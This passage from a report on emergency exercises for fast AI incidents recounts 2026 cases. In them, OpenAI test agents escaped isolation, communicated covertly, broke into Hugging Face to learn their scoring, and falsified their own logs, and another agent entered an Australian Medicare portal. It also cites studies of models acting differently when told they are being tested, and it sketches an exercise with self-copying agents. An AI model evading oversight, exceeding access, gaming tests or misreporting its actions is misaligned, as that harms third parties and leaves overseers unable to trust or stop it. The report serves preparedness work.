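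This simulation is much closer to free play. The AI's player can respond to the government, so a weak plan may fail during the session, and another roll of the dice can produce a different crisis. But the facilitator still has to judge what would happen, and a person cannot play a superhuman AI convincingly. Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, which could make the government's defences look better than they are. The simulation is also designed to explore how AI development might unfold over years, and each round covers several months, so players cannot learn whether they could agree on a shutdown within an hour.

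## What real AI incidents show about speed and responsibility

Two real incidents in 2026 give a better idea of how long it takes to notice a problem, tell the right people and shut something down. In June and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the systems of an Australian government agency and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had not asked the agents to do this. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but both left dated records of who knew what and when they told anyone else.

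### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with a test called ExploitGym. The agents ran without some of the usual safeguards, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them.

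OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
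| 5 July | The software store has crashed; responders find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
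| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The best chance to stop the attack came before it began. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 and 6 July did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the takeover of the software store as an ordinary security flaw, so they blocked the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and let the tests resume. Agents were communicating again about a day later. In Endsley's terms, this was mostly a second-level failure, because people at OpenAI had the facts but nobody with enough authority understood what they meant together. The decision on 27 June is also easier to criticise in hindsight, because agents attacking the nearest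 server during a test of hacking skill can look like a sign that the test is working.

After the attack, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in, and OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been doing. But OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.) The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. The companies took until a week after the attack to compare what they had found, whereas the agents had been sharing their discoveries within hours.

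### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was smaller, but the news took much longer to reach anyone who could act on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and took some non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

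OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing past training and test runs. At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and found the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began to verify the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

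| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The report lag for the Prime Minister's office was therefore about 92 days.

Services Australia seems to have handled the email as an ordinary report of a software flaw, which staff would reasonably check before alerting senior people. But OpenAI also said in the email that an AI model had used the flaw to get in, and staff apparently had no rule requiring them to pass such a message upwards at once. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, yet the agency did not ask the company for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

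OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for both the access and its response. The two-stage reporting that players suggested in Cyber Storm IX would have suited this case well. OpenAI could have sent a short first message in August saying that one of its agents had entered the portal and that details would follow.

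### How much a reporting deadline would have helped

The European Union and California already require some AI companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act tells providers of the most capable general-purpose models to do so "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies the Act, which OpenAI has signed, turns this into a number of days. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has its own limits:

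| Rule | Kind of incident | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days |
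| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

In both places the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a deadline cannot shorten the time before the company becomes aware. If a five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. If the government had then taken the same nine days, the Prime Minister's office would have heard after 68 days instead of 92. With a 15-day limit, it would have heard after 78 days.

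Even this assumes that the report would have gone to Australia. European reports go to the EU's AI Office and Californian ones to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to another suitable authority when lives are at risk. Neither set of rules requires the developer to tell a foreign victim. The rules may not have covered the Medicare breach. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The European rules apply to models on the EU market, and it is doubtful whether an internal research model counts.

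OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days after the alert of 19 July, well within the limits of five days or longer. It is harder to say when the company became aware of the incident, which is when a limit would start. A 15-day limit starting on 27 June, when responders found the message board, would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A five-day limit starting on 5 July would have expired the day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But a lawyer could reasonably say that there was nothing to report on either date, since the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. A deadline for reporting incidents therefore does little to get near misses reported, and in this case the near misses contained the most useful warning.

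Australia is now preparing its own rules. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws starting in 2027 might make AI companies report breaches. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that in November the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of its own arrangements, though it has not released the full report. Penalties might shorten the 29 days OpenAI took to write, but they will not shorten the nine days that then passed inside the government.

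### What a delay costs when a problem keeps doubling

The cost of a report lag depends on how fast the problem is growing. If a problem doubles every D hours and the report lag is L hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before leaders see it. Suppose that something happens at 4 p.m. and leaders hear about it in the next 8 a.m. briefing, so that L is 16. The table also gives the result if someone halves the lag:

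| Time to double (D) | Growth during a 16-hour lag | Growth during an 8-hour lag |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1.17 times | 1.08 times |
| 24 hours | 1.59 times | 1.26 times |
| 6 hours | 6.35 times | 2.52 times |
| 1 hour | 65,536 times | 256 times |

A briefing each morning is good enough for a problem that doubles every three days, as an epidemic might early on, but it is soon out of date when the problem doubles every hour.

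These figures are illustrative, and the last row is not a forecast, because real growth levels off, often quite soon. METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message. If "a few" means five, their number was doubling about every 53 minutes, and at that rate there would have been more than 13 million of them after another 16 hours. About 1,200 had taken part by the end of 13 July, five days after the board began. OpenAI had launched only tens of thousands of agents, and those with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for help. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, but a large number of runs ended early on 12 July.

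Other incidents would have other ceilings, such as the number of computers with a certain flaw or the amount of computing power an agent can obtain. Leaders would benefit from an estimate of the ceiling as well as the speed. A problem that can reach 1,200 agents inside one company needs a different response from one that can reach every server running a popular program, even if both double every hour at first.

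A long lag can be dangerous even when the ceiling is low, because the whole incident can be over before anyone hears of it. According to a timeline Willison took from an OpenAI talk, the agents gained high-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. A 16-hour lag would have been too long, and so would waiting for a meeting the next day, which is the pace at which most of the exercises described so far have run.

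Faster incidents also give defenders more to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. The defenders still had to work out which ones mattered. US-CERT had the same trouble with emails in 2006, but people wrote those, so they arrived more slowly.

### Who has the evidence, and who can stop the agents

In a pandemic, hospitals, laboratories and health departments can all see patients. In an AI incident, what each party can see and do is much more uneven:

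| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agents' tasks, actions and written reasoning | Its own models and tests |
| Cloud provider | Its customers' use of machines and networks | The machines and accounts that it rents out |
| Victim | Effects on its own systems | Access to those systems |
| Government | What the others report, and any intelligence of its own | Whatever it has the legal power to order, usually by way of one of the others |

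Hugging Face could cancel stolen passwords, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents using them, and OpenAI did not yet know that it needed to. If a model had copied itself to rented machines, the cloud provider might have been the only company able to stop it, and might not have known what the program was.

Even the developer, OpenAI, could not stop everything at once. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work with that family of models. It then found one more version still running, which it stopped on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Agents had also stored files in an account on another company's platform and used an application hosted by a third. A complete shutdown therefore required finding every copy and contacting other companies,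 whereas players in Robot Insurgency had hoped for a single switch.

The developer's evidence has weaknesses too. METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scoring system would read those records. About 7 per cent of the records it evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. A responder who relies on an agent's log may be relying on an account written by the agent under investigation.

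METR's investigation also shows how much outside investigators depend on the company they are investigating. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, so many and so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. It also said that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. METR took no payment and its main findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so they are probably sound within the limits of what it could examine. They came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

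METR has since argued for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It accepts, as The Decoder reported, that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. Officials in a fast incident will have to make decisions before either kind of inquiry is finished, using whatever the developer can tell them by phone, so there is good reason to practise that call in exercises.

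### What the response frameworks propose

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers how to detect, escalate and contain incidents in which an AI system is out of control. The researchers found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. This advice is relevant to the events of 27 June, when on-call staff had to judge whether to stop a test. A written rule could have required them to refer that decision to someone more senior when agents that should have been isolated communicated with each other. OpenAI now says it is centralising and strengthening its incident response.

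In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses more on how to stop the system. He separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, from accidental ones, in which control is lost through, for example, the interaction of many systems. For accidental incidents he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that engineers install beforehand, like the halts on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. For adversarial incidents he recommends increasingly drastic steps that someone has to authorise, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, to shutting down networks and data centres, and finally to cutting the power supply.

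A circuit-breaker can act faster than people can authorise a decision. A simple one might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by halting the test whenever isolated agents exchanged messages. A false alarm would have caused OpenAI some delay. But a false alarm that disconnected a hospital or a power station could kill people, so the case for letting a machine decide is much weaker there.

It is less clear which of the two responses the Hugging Face agents called for. Nobody designed them to cooperate, and their shared project grew out of faulty tasks, which sounds accidental. But they also worked around obstacles and falsified records, as an adversary would. Responders could not have known on the first day which description was right. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of his framework, but those were the steps that went wrong in both of OpenAI's incidents.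 His framework is also meant for catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and neither incident was nearly that severe.

One of his rules does apply directly. Responders should remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will be back where they started. OpenAI took the software store offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new message board the next day. On 19 July, agents from another internal model regained control of the store using material that earlier agents had left behind.

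### Incidents that unfold slowly, or that nobody notices

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over decisions and social and economic life. They propose seven indicators to watch for, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. If they are right, an exercise that rehearses only the first hours of a sudden emergency would prepare people for the less likely case.

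The paper's evidence is better on whether the warning signs exist than on how quickly control would be lost. It collects many examples of models deceiving people or resisting shutdown, mostly from experiments, but these cannot show how fast that loss would happen. The scale is also hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident. Level 1 is for behaviour seen only in research environments or controlled evaluations, which is where OpenAI's agents were running. Level 4 includes strategic concealment, measurable harm and three or more indicators in a single case, all of which arguably apply. Two careful officials could therefore rate the incident three levels apart, a wider gap than between orange and red in Cyber Storm IX.

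The two incidents of 2026 support a narrower version of the point. The break-ins were quick, and the agent in Australia apparently needed only about an hour, but noticing them was slow. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to look back through what Information Age describes as billions of runs, and nobody can say how many others it missed. Faster meetings would not have helped, because nobody knew there was a reason to call one.

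A late discovery also makes the reasons to hurry less obvious. The Medicare agent had finished its work long before August, so OpenAI may have felt it had time to write a thorough account. But the portal was still open to anyone else who found the same flaw, and Services Australia did not confirm it until 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

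## Designing the scenario and the play for a fast AI incident

In both of OpenAI's incidents, people were slowest at realising that something had happened and working out who else needed to know. An exercise that opens with the news that AI agents have broken into a cloud provider skips both steps. Its players would start at roughly the point OpenAI and Hugging Face had reached on 20 July, a week after the attack, when they realised they were investigating the same incident. A better exercise would make the players notice the problem, find one another and deal with the results of their own decisions.

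### What research on exercise design supports

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies to find out which practices make exercises more useful. Much of its advice would also suit exercises for AI incidents. Organisers should settle on one main aim early because several aims can conflict, although most of the exercises reviewed had more than one. A scenario should use real names, a realistic timescale and some ambiguity at the start. Players need specific decisions to make, with time limits. When important organisations were missing from an exercise, players made wrong assumptions about what those organisations could do.

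The evidence behind this advice is thin. Ten of the 15 studies evaluated a single exercise, often relying on the reflections of its designers. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Most of the 15 studies concerned tabletop exercises. None of the review's ten themes covers surprise starts, opposing teams or free play, so support for those has to come from other research, real incidents or argument.

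The table lists ten design elements for exercises on fast AI incidents. "Measured" means researchers have tested for the failure and counted it. "Cases" means the failure occurred in a real incident or a documented exercise. "Reasoning" means the element rests on an argument.

| Element | Failure it can expose | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no notice | Nobody on duty can act | Disruption to normal work | Measured |
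| Real holders of authority, and their deputies | The person who can decide is away, and the deputy is unsure of the limits | Senior people's time | Reasoning |
| Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and foreign counterparts | Each has part of the evidence and nobody combines it | Legal agreements and months of persuasion | Cases |
| Real contact lists and systems | Wrong numbers and unread inboxes | Risk of a false alarm | Measured |
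| Hidden true cause | Players commit themselves to the wrong culprit | Umpires must keep the facts consistent | Reasoning |
| Opposing team | The plan works only if the problem stands still | Skilled people to play it | Cases |
| Events that depend on players' acts | Bad decisions have no consequences | Umpires and much more preparation | Cases |
| Running clock | Good decisions come too late | Little time for reflection during play | Cases |
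| Channels that fail | People have no agreed fallback, or trust a forged message | A separate safety line that always works | Reasoning |
| No control-cell answers for a body that players could call | An absent organisation seems helpful and easy to reach | More organisations must take part | Reasoning |

Even the measured failures show only that a problem is common, because researchers did not compare exercises with and without these elements.

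### Calling real people without warning

The best measurements come from a study of disease reporting, RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008). Researchers posing as doctors and nurses telephoned American health departments and asked to report an urgent case. The departments' directors had agreed to the test, but the researchers asked them not to tell their staff. In 596 calls to 74 departments, the median time to reach someone who could act was eight minutes, but 28 departments had at least one call that never reached such a person. Thirty departments had predicted that callers would always get through within half an hour, and only nine of them managed it.

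The 30 departments were presumably sincere. They knew their procedure and assumed that it worked. Having a person answer first made callers much more likely to get through, while a dedicated round-the-clock line made no measurable difference. Similar test messages to Services Australia would have shown that staff checked its inbox for security tips only once a day. Organisers could run the same test on the security desks of AI developers and cloud providers, and ask each one beforehand how long it expects to take.

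Organisers can also run a whole exercise without notice. *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness* calls ordinary exercises "highly choreographed" and describes a kit that any hospital can use to rehearse the first 75 minutes after a disaster with many casualties. Hospital leaders agree to a one-week window, and one trusted member of staff knows the exact time. In the pilots, the emergency department and the hospital's command centre almost always failed to keep each other informed. In Philadelphia, Caum and Alles (2013) built a no-notice, unscripted exercise around a real influenza vaccination clinic at a boarding school, so some of the disruption also provided a public service.

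An AI exercise could copy the hospitals' arrangement. The head of each organisation would agree to a two-week window, and one person there would know the date. Everyone else would learn that the exercise had begun when the first signal arrived, clearly marked as part of it. The timing and the subject would surprise players, but they should never have to wonder whether the emergency is real.

Deputies matter because some leaders will be asleep or on aeroplanes at a surprise start. If a shutdown needs a minister, an agency head and a company's chief executive, and each is reachable within half an hour 80 per cent of the time, all three will be reachable only 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Organisers could draw lots on the morning of the exercise to decide which senior players are unavailable. This would show whether their deputies have been told what they may decide.

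### Who answers when a player calls

Companies and foreign governments will be harder to recruit than domestic agencies. A developer may fear showing competitors how it monitors its models, and a cloud provider has to protect its customers' secrets. Organisers will therefore be tempted to have the control cell play the missing participants, as it did for absent states in Crimson Contagion. This would remove most of the difficulty from an AI incident exercise, because a member of the control cell can hand over a developer's logs in seconds without consulting a lawyer.

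A stricter rule is that the control cell may not answer for any organisation that players could call in a real emergency. If the organisation is not taking part, the caller is told that there is no answer. This could be unfair to an organisation that would have answered in a real crisis, so evaluators should record the step as untested, not as a failure. The caller still gets useful practice in working out what to do without that organisation's help.

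Some exceptions are unavoidable. A rival government may refuse to take part in any exercise, but the players in Robot Insurgency thought China's cooperation would be vital. A former diplomat could play the Chinese side if she also imposes realistic delays for translation and approval. Starting with an allied country's real cyber agency makes sense, because officials who can't reach an ally at short notice are very unlikely to reach the Chinese government.

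### An opponent and a cause that nobody announces

Armed forces have the most experience of free play. Marine Corps Gazette's *Opposition Force 2025* (2019) quotes US Marine doctrine that "only in opposed, free-play exercises can we practice the art of war", because a fixed scenario removes the opponent's independent will. The head of the Marine Corps ordered a move away from scripted manoeuvres in 2018, according to *New Force-on-Force 'Free-Play' Training Will Teach Marines to Think on Their Feet* (2018). A writer in Marine Corps Gazette (2020) complained that such events were still "rarely true free play". Some followed a script or had commanders assign the victory, and there were too few controllers to observe each small team. This evidence is weaker than a trial, but it suggests that staffing is usually the main obstacle to free play, even where doctrine favours it.

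An AI incident exercise needs an opposing team even if the agents it simulates have no hostile intent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had none, but they worked around each obstacle that OpenAI's staff put in their way. A response plan could therefore fail if it assumes that agents will stay where responders found them. The opposing team should play the agents and look for ways around whatever the players do.

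The organisers should write down the true cause before play and seal it, so that umpires can't quietly change the facts to rescue the players and evaluators can compare the players' beliefs with the truth. Players should get evidence about the cause only if they ask the right organisation for it. They would then have to decide how sure they need to be before they act, which the players in Robot Insurgency never had to do.

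A fast AI incident is also one of the few large emergencies that organisers can rehearse in real time. A pandemic lasts for months, so an exercise has to skip most of it, but a six-hour crisis fits into a working day. Players can then see how much of the incident passes while they wait for legal advice.

Communication channels should fail in more than one way during the exercise. A dead telephone line tests whether people know which method to try next. A compromised chat system that seems to work tests whether they confirm important instructions by another route, which is probably the more valuable lesson for an AI incident. The organisers need a separate line for safety messages that nothing in the scenario can affect.

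### AI models as players, opponents and umpires

Human opponents are expensive, and an AI model could play the opponent at any hour. Wolfe tested an AI opponent in *Playing the Adversary* (2026), in a November 2025 exercise with 15 NATO defence attachés and military representatives. The model played Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, filed a protest at the United Nations and released staged footage of the boarding. This split the human players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. The model's fast replies also kept them under pressure.

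Experts who reviewed the game thought the model was too rational and predictable to play the Kremlin convincingly. It increased the pressure in measured steps whatever NATO did, and it explained what its moves achieved but not why it had chosen them. Wolfe used ChatGPT 4.0, which was already old, so newer models may do better. But some of the faults came from the instructions, which penalised escalation and contained almost nothing about how Russia's leader behaves.

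A deadline can change how a model plays. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and none ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. The number of games was small, but organisers who rehearse with an untimed AI opponent could find that it plays very differently under a deadline in the exercise itself.

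The wording of the instructions matters too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. In an exercise about misbehaving AI, a model that treats the exercise as a test of its values may therefore play a gentler opponent than the players would face in reality. Organisers could check for this by running the same turn with several versions of the instructions.

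Models seem less suitable as stand-ins for officials. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as business students in four crisis simulations. The closest model matched the students' choices 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but no model exceeded 33 per cent in the second. The models also justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an older comparison with 214 national security experts, found a similar weakness. The teams that the models simulated kept up a "farcical harmony", and describing the members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Newer models may argue more convincingly, but *The Patent Lottery* (2026) notes that researchers still report a "diversity collapse", in which models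 assigned different personalities give similar answers.

Coordination fails when people disagree, misunderstand one another or don't reply, and simulated ministries that cooperate politely would hide those failures. Worman and Rooney (2025), wargaming specialists at RAND, warn that using AI to impersonate decision-makers risks a "dangerous mirage of knowledge", though they see a use for it where other tools can check the results.

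A critic in War on the Rocks made the related point that Payne's study reveals more about how models behave in games than about nuclear crises between people. This is less of a drawback for an exercise on AI agents, because the opponent is supposed to be an AI model. The model should still only propose moves in writing, for a person to enter into the simulation, so that the exercise doesn't cause a real incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

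Language models may be most useful to the umpires, who have to work out consequences quickly. At the US Army War College, staff used them to compare the two sides' plans, suggest outcomes and write the intelligence reports for the next turn. War Room, the college's online journal, describes the trial as a success, although the models sometimes invented facts and staff had to check every report. Some of the commercial systems also raised security concerns. In an AI exercise, the umpires should not give the hidden facts to a model run by one of the companies taking part.

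### A six-hour exercise on AI agents in the cloud

Suppose a government wants to know whether it and several companies can recognise and stop AI agents spreading through cloud services. The exercise runs from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on a weekday. About 40 people play from their normal workplaces, three more form the opposing team, and 12 act as umpires and observers.

The sealed envelope contains these facts. An AI developer has told a group of agents to finish a large analysis of weather data by 3 p.m. The agents ran short of computing power and found a flaw in a management program installed on 4,000 cloud customers' machines. By 9 a.m. they have copied themselves onto 20 of these machines, and the number of copies doubles every 45 minutes. Cloud provider A hosts 60 per cent of the copies and provider B hosts the rest. Some of the traffic passes through an otherwise uninvolved neighbouring country.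 The agents have no hostile purpose, but they use so much computing power that other customers' services fail.

Nobody receives this account. Each organisation gets a small piece of it, or nothing:

| Player | What arrives at the start | What the player can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group's IT manager | The booking system is slow, and the cloud bill has tripled overnight | Switch the hospitals to paper |
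| Provider A's security desk | An alert about odd sign-ins, one of 30 alerts that morning | Suspend accounts on its own machines |
| Provider B's security desk | Nothing until a customer complains at 10.15 | Suspend accounts on its own machines |
| Developer's on-call engineer | A test is running faster than its machines should allow | Stop the original agents, but not the copies |
| Neighbouring country's cyber agency | Strange traffic through local servers | Share its records |
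| National cyber agency's duty officer | An email from the neighbouring agency, in a shared inbox | Ask companies for help and alert ministers |
| Responsible minister and deputy | Nothing; the minister is on a flight until 11.30 | Use whatever legal powers they really have |

At 9.40 a criminal group falsely claims responsibility online. If nobody acts, there will be 80 copies at 10.30, when the hospitals' booking system stops. By noon there will be 320, and card payments will fail at a supermarket chain. By 1.30 p.m. there will be 1,280, and a water company will lose its remote monitoring. The agents will occupy all 4,000 machines at about 2.44 p.m. The umpires do not share this count with the players, who see only the effects.

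The umpires also have rules for what follows from the players' decisions:

| If the players... | Then... |
|---|---|
| Suspend the accounts at provider A only | 60 per cent of the copies stop, and the others keep doubling |
| Stop the developer's test | The original agents stop, and the copies continue |
| Order companies to repair the flaw | The spread stops 90 minutes later |
| Disconnect a whole data centre | The copies there stop at once, and the hospitals lose patient records unless they have switched to paper |
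| Publicly blame the neighbouring country | Its cyber agency consults its ministers for two hours before sharing anything more |
| Discuss the shutdown on the compromised chat system | The opposing team may read the discussion and move copies first |

The opposing team tries to keep enough copies running to finish the analysis. It may make one new move every 20 minutes, using only access that the agents already have. For example, it might hide a copy in a backup or forge a message on the chat system. When a result is uncertain, an umpire writes down the odds, rolls a die and announces the effect within five minutes.

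Under these rules, a partial shutdown is useful mainly because it gives players more time for the repair, which they might not expect. Suppose that they suspend the accounts at provider A at 11.15, when there are 160 copies. This stops 96 copies, but the remaining 64 grow back to 160 in about an hour. In general, if the number of copies doubles every D minutes, stopping a fraction f of them gains D × log₂(1/(1 − f)) minutes, however many there were. Stopping 90 per cent would gain about two and a half hours. The repair takes 90 minutes, so without a partial shutdown, an order to start it after about 1.14 p.m. comes too late to keep the agents off the remaining machines.

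Play ends at 3 p.m., or earlier if the umpires confirm that no copies are left. Players carry on until then, even if they believe they have finished. If nobody has connected the signals to the developer by noon, the director records this, announces a reset and reveals the cause, so that the afternoon can still test the shutdown. Evaluators report results from before and after the reset separately. The director stops the exercise if a player has to respond to a real emergency, if an exercise message reaches someone outside the exercise, or if a player is about to change a live service. Anyone taking part can also stop play with an agreed phrase.

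### One decision, played two ways

The decision to suspend the accounts at provider A shows how much the design matters. In a scripted exercise, the control cell might send an inject at 11 a.m. saying that the developer has identified its agents at provider A, and ask players whether the government should request a suspension. The players agree after 15 minutes of discussion. Someone in the control cell, speaking for provider A, confirms the suspension at once. The next inject, at 11.30, says that the spread has slowed, which was in the script whatever the players decided. The after-action report might praise a swift decision and recommend clearer communication.

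In the six-hour exercise, players receive no request for a decision at 11 a.m. The duty officer at the cyber agency has read the email from abroad and heard about the hospitals, and wonders whether the two are connected. She calls the number on her list for provider A. The provider's real security desk answers and finds the odd sign-ins, but its lawyer wants a written request from someone with the authority to make one. The minister is still on a flight. The deputy asks whether a suspension would harm patients, and nobody knows until the hospital group checks which of its systems run on provider A.

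If the suspension doesn't happen until 12.45, there are 640 copies instead of the 160 there were at 11.15. Provider B still hosts 40 per cent of them, and the players may not have called it. Evaluators could then report three fixable problems: the lawyer's question took 25 minutes, the deputy did not know whether she could sign, and nobody asked where else the agents might be.

### Objections to surprise and free play

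People might mistake the exercise for a real emergency, as happened in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 during a no-notice missile drill. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) described the events to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that investigated them. At 8.05 a.m., the night-shift supervisor played the day shift a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer reportedly heard only that sentence and sent a real missile warning to the whole state at 8.07. The state's emergency agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one by the same route.

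The day-shift supervisor had misunderstood who the drill was for and was not there to oversee it. One person could send an alert alone, and the software used the same screen and confirmation question for tests and real warnings. West Hawaii Today's *Botched missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reported that the agency had also held six missile drills in eight days, far more than usual. The agency later decided to warn supervisors of every drill, require two people for each alert and keep a correction ready to send.

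These rules also suit an AI exercise. Every message should be labeled as part of an exercise, and none should include a phrase that contradicts the label. A supervisor who knows about the exercise should be present at each site. Players should use their real telephones and contact lists, but at the last step they should read the shutdown command aloud to an observer instead of entering it. The exercise will not test whether the command works, so engineers would have to test that separately, but this limitation is acceptable when the command could disconnect a hospital.

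Embarrassment is probably the main reason that senior people avoid free play. Several hospitals declined to join the no-notice pilots, and the organisers promised those that joined that they would keep no record of individual hospitals' results. A government exercise could not make that promise, because somebody has to fix the failures, but it could report them by role and leave out names. Ministers could also help by saying beforehand that they expect the exercise to go badly, which would make a poor result less newsworthy.

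The exercise takes less staff time than it seems. Fifty-five people playing for six hours comes to 330 working hours, a tiny fraction of the time spent on Cyber Storm IX, which had 2,200 players over three days. Preparation will take much more time than the play, because the organisers have to write rules for things that players may never do, but they can reuse most of the rules by changing the hidden cause and the services that fail. The disruption to normal work is harder to reduce. Health departments that refused RAND's test calls most often cited the burden on staff, and a security desk cannot stop watching for real attacks while it plays.

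The findings could also help an attacker. If a report reveals that nobody at a certain provider answers the telephone before 8 a.m., an attacker could strike before then. Organisers can share such details only with the people who will fix the weaknesses, and publish them after a later test shows that the fix works. Secrecy should end on a fixed date so that it can't be used to bury the findings. An attacker may also find the weaknesses without the report.

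Free play also makes results hard to compare, since two teams may face different problems by lunchtime. The organisers can reduce this difficulty by scripting the opening. Every team would receive the same signals at the same times, and the opposing team would make no moves of its own until 10 a.m. or until the players first interfere with the agents. The organisers could then fairly compare how long each team took to link two of the signals. Later results would be more useful for judging how a team handled its own difficulties than for ranking the teams. Teams must not talk to one another between runs, and the organisers have to change the hidden cause once people know it.

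### From scripted practice to free play

Few organisations should begin with the six-hour exercise, since untrained players would reveal little about the plan. A gradual sequence would let them find the cheap problems first:

| Stage | What players do | Notice | When to move on |
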